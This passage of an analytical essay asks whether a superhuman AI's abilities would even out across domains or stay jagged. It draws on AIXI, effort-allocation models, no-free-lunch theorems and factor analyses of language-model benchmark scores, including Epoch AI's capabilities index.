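If one capacity drove performance in every domain, raising it would improve performance in all of them, and nobody would have to find or repair individual weaknesses. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" shows the appeal of this idea, where optimization means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The chess computer Deep Blue could only steer chess games towards victory, so improving it helped only its chess. Improving whatever lets the engineer learn new fields should help in all of them.

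Genewein and colleagues give some theoretical support for such a capacity in AI. Prediction can be treated as a search through hypotheses and planning as a search through possible courses of action, so a better search method would improve both. They also argue that a model trained to predict a broad enough range of data approximates a universal predictor, which could learn any regularity a computer can represent.

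Yet a capacity that raises every ability need not raise each by the same amount. In the simplest model, the margin mᵢ in domain i depends on the general capacity g:

mᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢg

Here aᵢ is the margin when g is zero, and bᵢ is how much the margin grows when g rises by one unit. The table shows two abilities whose margins start at 1 and 3 on an arbitrary scale.

| Effect of one more unit of g | Margins at g = 0 | Margins at g = 2 | Margins at g = 4 |
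|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on both | 1 and 3 | 3 and 5 | 5 and 7 |
| 1 on the lagging ability, 2 on the leading one | 1 and 3 | 3 and 7 | 5 and 11 |
| 2 on the lagging ability, 1 on the leading one | 1 and 3 | 5 and 5 | 9 and 7 |

When g affects both abilities equally, the difference between them stays the same, although the ratio shrinks. When g affects the leading ability more, the difference grows. When it affects the lagging one more, the margins meet at g = 2 and then separate again, with the order reversed. The two abilities rise together perfectly in all three rows. So even if test scores had a strong general factor, the margins could converge, stay apart or diverge.

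Greater general intelligence may help more in some domains than in others. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* divides expertise into accurate mental representations, which are knowledge of what matters in a particular kind of situation, and the ability to use them to simulate what would happen. A general capacity could improve simulation in every domain, but representations are specific to a domain. Knowing which way of attaching a harness would injure someone helps a firefighter but is of little use in chess. Representations also work only if the domain is predictable enough. The paper cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that medicine and firefighting are fairly predictable and that the future prices of individual stocks are almost entirely unpredictable. Greater general intelligence should therefore help a firefighter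 more than a stock picker.

People may still be well short of the best possible performance in the less predictable domains. The paper concludes that an AI could improve substantially on human prediction, perhaps even in areas that people find too hard, and the superforecasters are some evidence for that. But the gains are unlikely to be equal, because some domains are more predictable than others.

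### The theoretical limit

The most formal argument begins with a definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. They imagined an agent that interacts with an environment, which can be anything from a simple game to a simulated world containing other agents. At each step the agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. The agent's intelligence is its average performance across every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones:

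Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

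AIXI is the hypothetical agent with the highest possible score:

AIXI = the agent π that maximizes Υ(π)

AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted what happened and lowers that of the others. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, given those probabilities and what it might learn later, so it explores only while the information is likely to increase that reward. It follows the same procedure for playing chess and running a laboratory, and doesn't need to be told which it is doing.

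Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat AIXI as the upper end of a continuum of intelligence. AIXI has no speciality, and every better agent is in some sense a better approximation of it, so one could infer that systems become more alike, and more even, as they approach it. Genewein and colleagues do not draw that inference, and say that actual systems may have jagged profiles even though the measure of intelligence itself rises smoothly with computing power, given ideal algorithms.

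Like a domain score, this average can hide extreme unevenness. If there were only three environments, weighted 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, an agent that scored 1 in the first and 0 in the others would tie with one that did the reverse. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that agents with similar scores below the maximum can have very different abilities.

The agent with the highest possible average score can also be uneven. Suppose an agent must choose one of two doors and can never go back. In one possible environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 and the right door to nothing. In the other, the rewards are reversed. The agent can't tell which environment it is in, but the first is simpler and has a weight of 2/3, against 1/3 for the second. An agent that tosses a coin expects 0.5 in each environment, so its profile is perfectly even and its weighted average is 0.5. An agent that always goes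 left gets 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, for a weighted average of 0.67. AIXI would go left because that maximizes the average, and its profile would be as uneven as possible.

Most environments are more forgiving than this, and an agent that can learn from its mistakes will often do well in many of them. Still, the example shows that AIXI's guarantee is about its average performance across environments. No other agent has a higher average, but another can do better in a particular environment. Genewein and colleagues add that a specialized method, such as training a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a limited set of tests, and that AIXI is certain to do better only once the set is broad enough.

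No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs and no general method exists for calculating K. Real systems can only approximate it with limited computing power, and good approximations are easier to find for some problems than for others. A chess program, for example, can play extremely well without searching the whole game tree, which even a superintelligence could not do. According to Genewein and colleagues, for many problems the only way to learn how good a feasible approximation can be may be to find one and run it. There is therefore no reason to assume that a real system would come equally close to the best possible performance in every domain.

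The Legg-Hutter formula also contains no human baseline. Even if a system performed as well as possible at everything, its lead over people would vary by task, because people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly but are far from perfect at Go. Restricting the measure to tasks that interest people would make it more relevant, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and people would still be better at some of those tasks than at others.

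### What "evening out" can mean

The arguments seem stronger than they are partly because "evening out" can mean three things. A system could have no gaps below human level, exceed people by the same margin in every domain, or perform close to the best possible level in every domain. The invented scores below show how these differ. The best human again scores 1, and the best possible scores are 4 in persuasion and 100 in software engineering.

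| Outcome | Persuasion | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| No gaps below human level | 1.1 | 60 |
| Equal margins | 3 | 3 |
| Near the ceiling everywhere | 3.9 | 98 |

The arguments from self-repair and convertibility mainly support the claim that a superhuman AI would have no gaps. A system that does AI research better than people, or can obtain such research, can raise most of its abilities above the human level if it can get adequate feedback. A single underlying capacity would have the same result if it rose far enough and had some effect on every ability. AIXI has the highest possible average performance, but the example of the two doors shows that this does not guarantee performance near the ceiling everywhere.

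None of the four arguments establishes that the margins would be equal. In this example, equal margins would conflict with performing near the ceiling. A system can't score more than 4 in persuasion, so to match that in software engineering it would have to score at least 96 percent below the maximum. A system could have equal margins and perform near the ceiling only if people happened to fall equally far short of the ceiling in every domain.

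The most defensible version of the case for evening out is that a superhuman AI could end up with little room for improvement in any domain. A system near the limit of possible performance everywhere would still lead people by very different amounts, but more training would do little to raise even the ability where its lead was smallest. By repairing its own weaknesses, a system would move toward that limit for as long as the improvements were possible and worth making.

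## The case that a superhuman AI would stay uneven

A system near the limit of possible performance in every domain would have little left to improve. Before then, some of its abilities could be much further from their limits than others, because they had started improving later, received less effort or were harder to test. These gaps could last long after the weakest ability had passed the human level.

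### A head start

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that an AI's performance doubles every four months in every domain, and that one domain is two years behind the rest. When that domain reaches the level of the best human, the others passed that level two years earlier and have doubled six times since, so they are 2⁶ = 64 times as good as the best human.

At that moment the system has no gaps left, but its strongest ability scores 64 times as high as its weakest. How that difference changes afterward depends on how fast the trailing domain grows. In the table, scores in the leading domains keep doubling every four months, and the best human scores 1.

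| Trailing domain doubles every | When its gap closes | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64 and 1 | 512 and 8 | 4,096 and 64 |
| 8 months | 64 and 1 | 512 and 2.8 | 4,096 and 8 |
| 2 months | 64 and 1 | 512 and 64 | 4,096 and 4,096 |

An AI that reaches human level in one domain after surpassing it in all the others will be uneven at that point. Whether it stays uneven depends on later progress, because the gap shrinks only if the weaker domain improves faster than the stronger ones.

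A head start would matter less if performance rose by one point every four months instead of doubling. The lead would stay at six points while both margins grew, reaching 36 and 30 points after ten years.

In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick discusses a drawing by Tomas Pueyo in which human ability stays mostly fixed while AI ability grows until even the AI's relative weaknesses exceed what any person can do. The abilities of Pueyo's AI are still uneven at that point, but the unevenness no longer matters to people.

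An AI can improve in every domain and stay just as uneven in relative terms. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are questions the model can answer correctly, and the planks between them are its guesses about everything else, which are less reliable on longer spans. Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens these to 1 and 4 metres, so the model becomes more reliable everywhere, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones.

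In Gans's model, the average squared error on a span is proportional to its length. If we add a person to the example whose errors everywhere are as large as those on a 5-metre span, the original model would beat the person on the short spans and lose on the long ones. After the doubling, it would win on both, with errors one fifth as large as the person's on the short spans and four fifths as large on the long ones. Its errors on the long spans would still be four times those on the short ones, so its relative unevenness would not have changed.

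Gans proves a general version of this for known answers that lie at random along a line, where the standard deviation of the gaps always equals their average length. But a developer who knows where the long spans are doesn't have to place pylons at random. In the example, the doubling added one pylon to each span. Putting both new pylons in the 8-metre span would have left one span of 2 metres and three of about 2.7, which is almost even. It would also have made a better bridge, because the average span under a walker's feet would have fallen from 6.8 metres to 2.5, compared with 3.4 when each span gets one pylon.

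### Limited effort

In Gans's bridge analogy, a pylon takes the same effort to build anywhere on the bridge. But if the same effort improves an AI more in some domains than in others, the best way to use that effort may leave the system uneven.

Let bᵢ be the effort that a developer puts into domain i, out of a total budget B, and suppose that performance in that domain is aᵢ log bᵢ. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, since each doubling of effort adds the same amount of performance, and aᵢ sets the size of that amount. The weight wᵢ is the value that the developer places on one unit of performance in domain i. The developer wants to choose the split that maximizes:

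Σ wᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ, where Σ bᵢ = B

At the best split, a little more effort must be worth the same in every domain, because otherwise the developer could gain by moving effort from one domain to another. The value of a little more effort in domain i is the derivative, wᵢaᵢ / bᵢ. Setting this equal to the same constant λ in every domain gives bᵢ = wᵢaᵢ / λ. Since the amounts must add up to B, λ = Σ wⱼaⱼ / B, and so:

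bᵢ = B wᵢaᵢ / Σ wⱼaⱼ

For two domains with a = (4, 1), equal weights and a budget of 100, the formula assigns 80 units to the first and 20 to the second. The table compares this split with two others, using natural logarithms.

| Split of effort | Performance in the first domain | Performance in the second domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best total: 80 and 20 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 20.5 |
| Equal effort: 50 and 50 | 15.6 | 3.9 | 19.6 |
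| Equal performance: 3.1 and 96.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

If the best human scored 2 in both domains, the best split would make the system superhuman in both, by margins of 15.5 and 1. Making the two scores equal would reduce the total by more than half. A developer would prefer equal scores only if a unit of performance in the second domain were worth about 120 times as much as one in the first.

The scores would stay uneven with a larger budget. With 1,000 units, the best split is 800 and 200, which gives scores of 26.7 and 5.3. The difference between them grows from 14.5 to 21.4. The ratio falls from 5.9 to 5.0, but it would never fall below 4, however large the budget.

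This example assumes that each ability is valuable on its own. If a project needs both abilities and its result is only as good as the weaker one, the developer should choose equal performance. Mollick thinks AI companies already concentrate on the weaknesses that hold their systems back, and he cites the rapid improvement in mathematics once it became an obvious barrier. That pressure makes a system more even, but it ends once the weakness is no longer a barrier.

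An uneven system can be more powerful than a balanced one that takes the same effort to build, even if its abilities depend on one another. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online post from 2014, describes hypothetical systems with scores from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific ability, whose power is the product of the three scores. If systems scoring (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all took the same effort to build, their power would be 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided one would give the most power for that effort.

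The post's result depends on the assumed costs and on the assumption that specialists combine badly. In the post, joining a (100, 5, 5) system to a (5, 100, 5) system gives only (21, 21, 5). If each system could pass on the questions the other answers better, the pair would score (100, 100, 5), and adding a third specialist would raise all three scores to 100.

### Uneven effects of training

Developers don't directly choose how much each ability gains from training. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its internal numbers, each meant to reduce its errors on the training objective. These adjustments improve some abilities and barely change others. Shu and Wei propose a formal model of this process in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026).

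The paper measures how strongly each adjustment affects each ability and converts these effects into shares, which it calls "optimization energy". The shares add up to one, so a larger share for one ability leaves less for the others. The paper also accounts for coupling, in which training that improves one ability helps or harms another. Its main theorem is that if the shares stay unequal, the abilities' gains must differ by at least an amount that depends on how unequal the shares are.

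The proof does not establish the theorem. It gives a minimum gain for each ability, but abilities can exceed their minimums by different amounts. Suppose one ability receives three units of energy early in training, and another receives one unit later, when each unit produces three times as much improvement. Both abilities improve by the same amount, even though they received unequal energy. The theorem follows if a unit of energy always produces the same gain, but that is a much stronger assumption than the one Shu and Wei make.

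They also define jaggedness as the variance of the gains, which can differ from the unevenness of the abilities. If two abilities start at 1 and 3 and gain 2 and 0, the gains are unequal but both abilities end at 3.

Shu and Wei make five predictions, none of which they have tested. One is that unequal shares early in training should predict unequal gains later better than model size does. Another is that making a model larger without broadening its training objective should improve it in general but leave it uneven. They acknowledge that the results depend on how researchers define and measure the abilities. Their proposed model also doesn't include a human baseline.

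### Feedback and access

*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay on which tasks machines take over, suggests that the easier something is to measure, the easier it is to automate. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, the policy researcher Helen Toner explained why this might keep AI uneven. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and a signal rewards the good ones, so the model can improve quickly where a reliable signal exists. Mathematics and programming have such signals, but business strategy lacks one because nobody knows for years whether a strategy has worked. Arranging several children's summer camps around their friends and the available dates also lacks a reliable signal.

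Feedback can come much faster in some domains than in others. A programming test that takes one minute could be run about 5 million times in ten years, one after another. A business strategy that takes two years to judge could be tested five times. An AI might try a thousand strategies in a thousand companies at once, but it would still have only five chances to learn from the results and adjust. A better learner would get more out of each round, but also more out of each programming test.

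Slow feedback also limits how well a system can fix its own weaknesses, but it would not necessarily stop the system from becoming superhuman, because people face the same delays. Simulations or substitute measures that give faster results could also help, if success in them predicted success in practice.

Toner gave three other reasons for lasting unevenness. The first is that some information is much easier to give to a model. A programmer can paste in an entire code base, but a colleague of hers who manages research money at Georgetown University works with several awkward financial systems and partly outdated guidance, and has to know which people to ask for exceptions. The second is that some settings contain opponents who try to make the AI fail. The third is that some work requires physical experience. A scientist who has spent 40 years building and repairing laboratory equipment can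 give advice over a video call, but an AI without that experience might struggle to do the same.

Access to information is the most likely of these to limit a system that is already highly intelligent. In *What's left for humans?*, the AI researcher Jason Wei expects most gaps between AI and people to be temporary but thinks private knowledge could give people a lasting advantage. For example, sellers of expensive homes often don't advertise them publicly, and matchmakers depend on knowing the right people. A system could be superhuman in property dealing and still have a smaller lead over people there than in mathematics, where it doesn't need private knowledge to work on a problem.

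Opponents could also make a superhuman AI's performance uneven. An AI that defends computer networks may face attackers with equally capable AI, whereas a chemical compound does not become harder to analyse when the chemist has better tools. The AI might still far outperform human defenders against the same attackers, so opponents affect its success rate more directly than its lead over people.

Toner said that continued jaggedness is consistent with AI eventually becoming better than people at "most or all things", but her main concern was the period before that. She compared it to hot and cold fluids mixing in a box. The temperature will eventually be uniform, but if the flow is turbulent, intense hot and cold patches last a long time. This comparison supports a long and uneven transition, but not permanent unevenness.

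People may also overestimate the effect of feedback, because improvement is hard to notice where performance is hard to measure. An AI may seem to lag in persuasion or strategy partly because nobody has a good test of either. Measurements of present systems can show how much ability differs between domains only where good tests exist.

### No free lunch

More generally, the no-free-lunch theorems seem to imply that no learner can be good at everything. Wolpert, who published the first of them, states in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average.

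Suppose two forecasters predict whether each of the next two days will be dry or wet. Forecaster A predicts that both days will be dry, and forecaster B predicts a wet day and then a dry one. The table shows how many days each gets right.

| Actual weather | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, dry | 2 | 1 |
| Dry, wet | 1 | 0 |
| Wet, dry | 1 | 2 |
| Wet, wet | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

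Any other pair of predictions would also average 1. Past weather makes no difference, because the average counts every continuation equally, including those that break every earlier pattern. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains the general case in the same way, saying that every situation in which a method does well has an inverse in which it does badly.

Averaged equally over all possible problems, a superintelligence would do only as well as people, who are learners too, and both would do only as well as a coin toss, because most possible problems have no pattern to learn. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that all possible problems are equally likely "misguided" and seemingly absurd for real situations. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some methods do better than others on average if simpler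 patterns count for more, although a computer could not run its ideal methods in finite time. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) adds that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

Wolpert weights all problems equally as a mathematical tool, without claiming that they are equally likely, and he points out that rejecting this weighting does not show which algorithm to use. An algorithm does well when its built-in assumptions fit the problems it faces. Those assumptions will probably fit some domains better than others, which is a modest reason to expect unevenness. But the theorem does not limit how well one algorithm could fit all the domains that matter to people, or how similar its margins in those domains could be.

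*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) proves a stricter version that doesn't use averages. Every learner that looks for patterns in streams of zeros and ones fails on some task that another such learner can master. But that task could involve a sequence that interests nobody, and the learner that masters it need not be a person. A system could fail on many such tasks and still exceed people in every domain on any ordinary list.

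### Specialists and generalists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue for specialization, partly from the no-free-lunch theorem. They start with human intelligence, which they consider specialized too. Evolution made humans good at what survival required, such as moving around and making sense of what they see, and left them poor at much else. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, so on this view he is good at chess only by human standards.

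People may be much further from the best possible chess than from the best possible walking. If so, an AI could surpass them by more in chess than in walking, even if its training favoured no ability over another.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think the human brain is extremely general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people always have limited time and memory, with which they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This reply is convincing on the question of margins, because a human baseline measures what people achieve in the time available, regardless of what they could learn in a billion years.

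Goldfeder and colleagues also base their case against generalist AI on finite resources. If a system divided a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each would get almost none, so a system that concentrated on a few would do better at those. Training for several tasks can also cause negative transfer, in which the tasks need the same limited capacity in the network or require opposite changes to its weights. They conclude that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry is unlikely to do either as well as a specialist.

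But the number of domains that people care about is finite, and a generalist does not have to match the best specialist to surpass humans. It could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and worse than a laundry robot at folding shirts, and still do both better than any human. It could also contain its own specialists. Some current models send each query to a selected part of the network, which Goldfeder and colleagues regard as specialization inside an apparently general system. Whether such a system would be even depends on how much effort went into each part and how much that effort improved it.

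Goldfeder and colleagues allow for an AI that surpasses people in every domain. They propose aiming for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks humans can't do. They would judge it by how fast it adapts. At any given moment, such a system would have practised only some tasks, so it might be far better at those even if it could become superhuman at all of them.

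### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel go further and doubt that an AI will exceed people at virtually everything. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines abilities and failures in patterns that people don't expect from one another. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are vastly many goals and environments, and success in one may not bring success in another.

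AI systems have a very different architecture from brains, and evolution did not shape them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore expect people to keep some advantages as long as the architectures differ. They think superintelligence is much less likely than what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls hyperintelligence. Her category includes superintelligence, so they presumably mean the hyperintelligences that far exceed people in some ways and fall well short in others.

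Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate the difference with programs that recognise objects in photographs. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that people see no change, yet the program mistakes one object for another. Research from 2019 found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this to mean that the programs use an alien method, which fails in different cases from human vision. They compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence.

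An AI that works differently from a brain is likely to make different mistakes, but those mistakes needn't leave it below the human level in any domain. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain and beats everyone at long division. Whether people stay ahead anywhere depends on how large the AI's average lead is compared with how much that lead varies between domains. Suppose there are 1,000 domains and the AI's lead follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With an average lead of 2, people would still be better in about 23 domains. With an average of 3 they would be better in about one, and with an average of 4 probably none. But if the standard deviation grew in proportion as the average rose from 2, the number would stay at about 23 however large the average became.

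An AI that exceeded people in 977 of 1,000 domains might still count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, which requires this only in virtually all domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give good reasons to expect exceptions, but much weaker ones to expect so many that AI would not meet the definition. Mollick gives a more specific reason for doubt. He points out that language models do not permanently learn new tasks as they work, and that this may be harder to fix than researchers expect. If it is not fixed, AI could stay below the human level in a lot of work. But it is an engineering problem that companies are trying to solve, and a difference in architecture does not make it impossible to solve.

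Even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, the question of whether an AI above the human level would be uneven still has an answer, because it is hypothetical and assumes a system with no gaps. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that use people and AI, defines a similar case. It calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain, but does not specify by how much in each. The model treats coordination separately, so a supercompetent AI could still be worse than people at coordinating.

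The question also applies to the domains where an AI with gaps is superhuman. An AI with gaps in 23 of 1,000 domains would still lead people in the other 977, and head starts, limited effort and slow feedback could make those leads just as uneven as if it had no gaps. But people could still do better than the AI in the 23, and would probably care more about those than about whether its lead elsewhere was threefold or a thousandfold.

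## Whether abilities rise together in present AI systems

If one capacity drives everything an AI does, a model that beats its rivals at mathematics should usually beat them at programming and law too, but it may not if developers have to improve each ability separately. Researchers can check this because developers and independent testers run hundreds of models on the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The method comes from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor explained this.

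### Extracting a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The four invented models below all outscore the best human in both domains, with margins measured in points.

| Model | Margin in mathematics | Margin in persuasion | Standardised mathematics | Standardised persuasion | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | −1.34 | −1.26 | −1.84 |
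| B | 20 | 2 | −0.45 | −0.63 | −0.76 |
| C | 30 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| D | 40 | 5 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.84 |

The first step is to standardise each column by converting it to z-scores, calculated from the models' scores instead of people's, so that no test dominates because of its units. The next is to calculate the correlation r between the columns, which is 1 if they rise in perfect step and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Here r is 0.99. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. With two positively correlated tests it weights both equally, and its share of the total variance is:

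share = (1 + r) / 2 = 0.995

One general score therefore accounts for 99.5 percent of the variation in the table. Factor analysis is a closely related method for finding quantities that explain only the variation the tests share.

Yet model D leads people by 40 points in mathematics and 5 in persuasion. Standardising removed that difference because it compares D with the other three models, and D is the best of the four at both. The factor describes only how models differ from one another, not how far any of them exceeds people. The gap between the two margins grows from 9 points in A to 35 in D, even though the abilities are almost perfectly correlated. A measure needs a human baseline to detect this, like the one in the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues.

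The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. It would be 50 percent for two unrelated tests and 10 percent for ten. Researchers therefore often use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the factors from random tables of the same size.

A general factor can also appear because abilities improve over time. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children between 5 and 15 because both increase with age. Newer AI models are better than older ones at almost everything, so scores on two tests will correlate across models from different years even if companies improved the abilities they measure through separate work.

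### Factor studies

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, after removing near-duplicates from a much larger collection. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with a usual average of 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. The researchers had expected to find four narrower abilities beneath it but found only one, which combined reading with specialised knowledge.

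The choice of tests partly explains why these correlations are so strong. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. Language models also don't get tired, so they can take tests of a thousand questions or more, which have very little random error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than the human figure.

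Other researchers found more factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three factors. The largest, comprehension, explained 33 percent of the variation that the tests shared. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) mentions another analysis that found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and notes that the number of factors depends on the rule for keeping them as well as on the data. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes these conflicting results partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

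The newest studies still find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), that factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. The paper treats this as a limitation of current testing, because many benchmarks appear to measure much the same thing.

Zhu's study used public scores from July 2026 for 421 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. The main analysis covered the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the common variance. When Zhu subtracted the estimated rise in each score with release date and repeated the analysis, that share fell to 59.6 percent. With so few configurations, the true change could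 be anything from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, but Zhu still found one general factor in the adjusted scores using parallel analysis.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made a similar adjustment for progress over time using 19 models and five benchmarks, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90 to 77 percent. Progress over time seems to explain part of the general factor, but probably not all of it. Models that do better on one test than others from the same period tend to do better on other tests too.

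One of Zhu's tests suggests that models have some separate strengths that an overall score doesn't reflect, though these are small compared with what the models have in common. Zhu held out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, and these did not form a factor of their own. For these four, the average of the others explained 77 percent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 percent. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

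Measurement error can also look like separate strengths. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models, warns that total scores on public leaderboards contain substantial noise, so a difference in rank may not reflect a difference in ability.

### What remains after the general factor

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the differences in benchmark scores that remain once general capability is removed. The first component, which represents general capability, explained only about half of the variance in scores across its benchmarks. That is less than in the studies above, probably in part because the benchmarks are more varied and include video questions, computer use and a factory-building game.

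The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, in which an AI carries out many steps by itself, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". This pattern seems to reflect Anthropic's focus on software agents.

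Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look almost the same in both worlds. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Companies' large spending on specialised training data is somewhat better evidence, although training on this data may also improve other abilities.

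For superhuman systems, the distinction between a deep and a contingent world matters more than the size of the factor. A lagging ability would rise with the rest in a deep world, though perhaps at a different speed, whereas in a contingent world it would rise only as long as somebody paid to improve it.

Claude's relative weakness in mathematics later nearly disappeared, while its relative strength in software engineering persisted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that most generations of Claude had done better at software engineering than their general scores predicted, and that recent models still did. But the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores, closer than those of earlier models.

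Krakauer thinks AI abilities are becoming more diverse. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 80 percent among seven models from the next six months, and 64 percent among four later models, by which time companies had begun to release models that reason at length before answering.

Four models are too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. Noise could also explain the decline. Models released in the same few months have similar abilities, so noise accounts for more of the difference between them, and its share grows as scores approach the maximum. When Krakauer added models in order of release and kept the older ones, the first component stayed above 90 percent.

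Krakauer also reports that the benchmarks mostly became negatively correlated after he removed the general factor, with an average correlation of −0.24 across five tests. Most of this follows from the arithmetic of removing the factor, so it is weak evidence that being good at one thing comes at the expense of another. If the factor weights the five tests equally, what remains of each model's scores must add up to zero, because the remainders are deviations from that model's own average. If the remainders also have equal variances, their average correlation must be −1/4.

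Within those correlations, competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic grouped with short programming exercises. The two pairs may reflect distinct abilities, but the first is also much harder than the second, so difficulty alone might have produced the grouping.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI relies on the general factor to compare models from different years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Few models have been tested on all the benchmarks, so Epoch estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on several of them. A model gets a higher score for doing better on harder benchmarks.

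The relation between a model's index C and its expected score on a benchmark is an S-shaped curve. In a simple form, where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose index equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Suppose α is 0.1 and an index consists of two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in software, each with a difficulty of 140. The table shows three models that would all get an index of 140.

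| Model | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 27% |
| Y | 27% | 73% |
| Z | 50% | 50% |

Model X performs in mathematics like a model with an index of 150 and in software like one with an index of 130, and Model Y does the opposite. A single score doesn't show this difference, but such extreme profiles seem to be uncommon. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It cautions that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose scores span many years.

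Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* restores some of the detail by calculating separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These scores still don't measure how far a model is ahead of people, because benchmark difficulty is based on how language models perform. A model that scores 150 in both mathematics and software engineering is equally advanced in both compared with other models, but it could be far ahead of the best mathematician and behind the best programmer.

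### Growth in different domains

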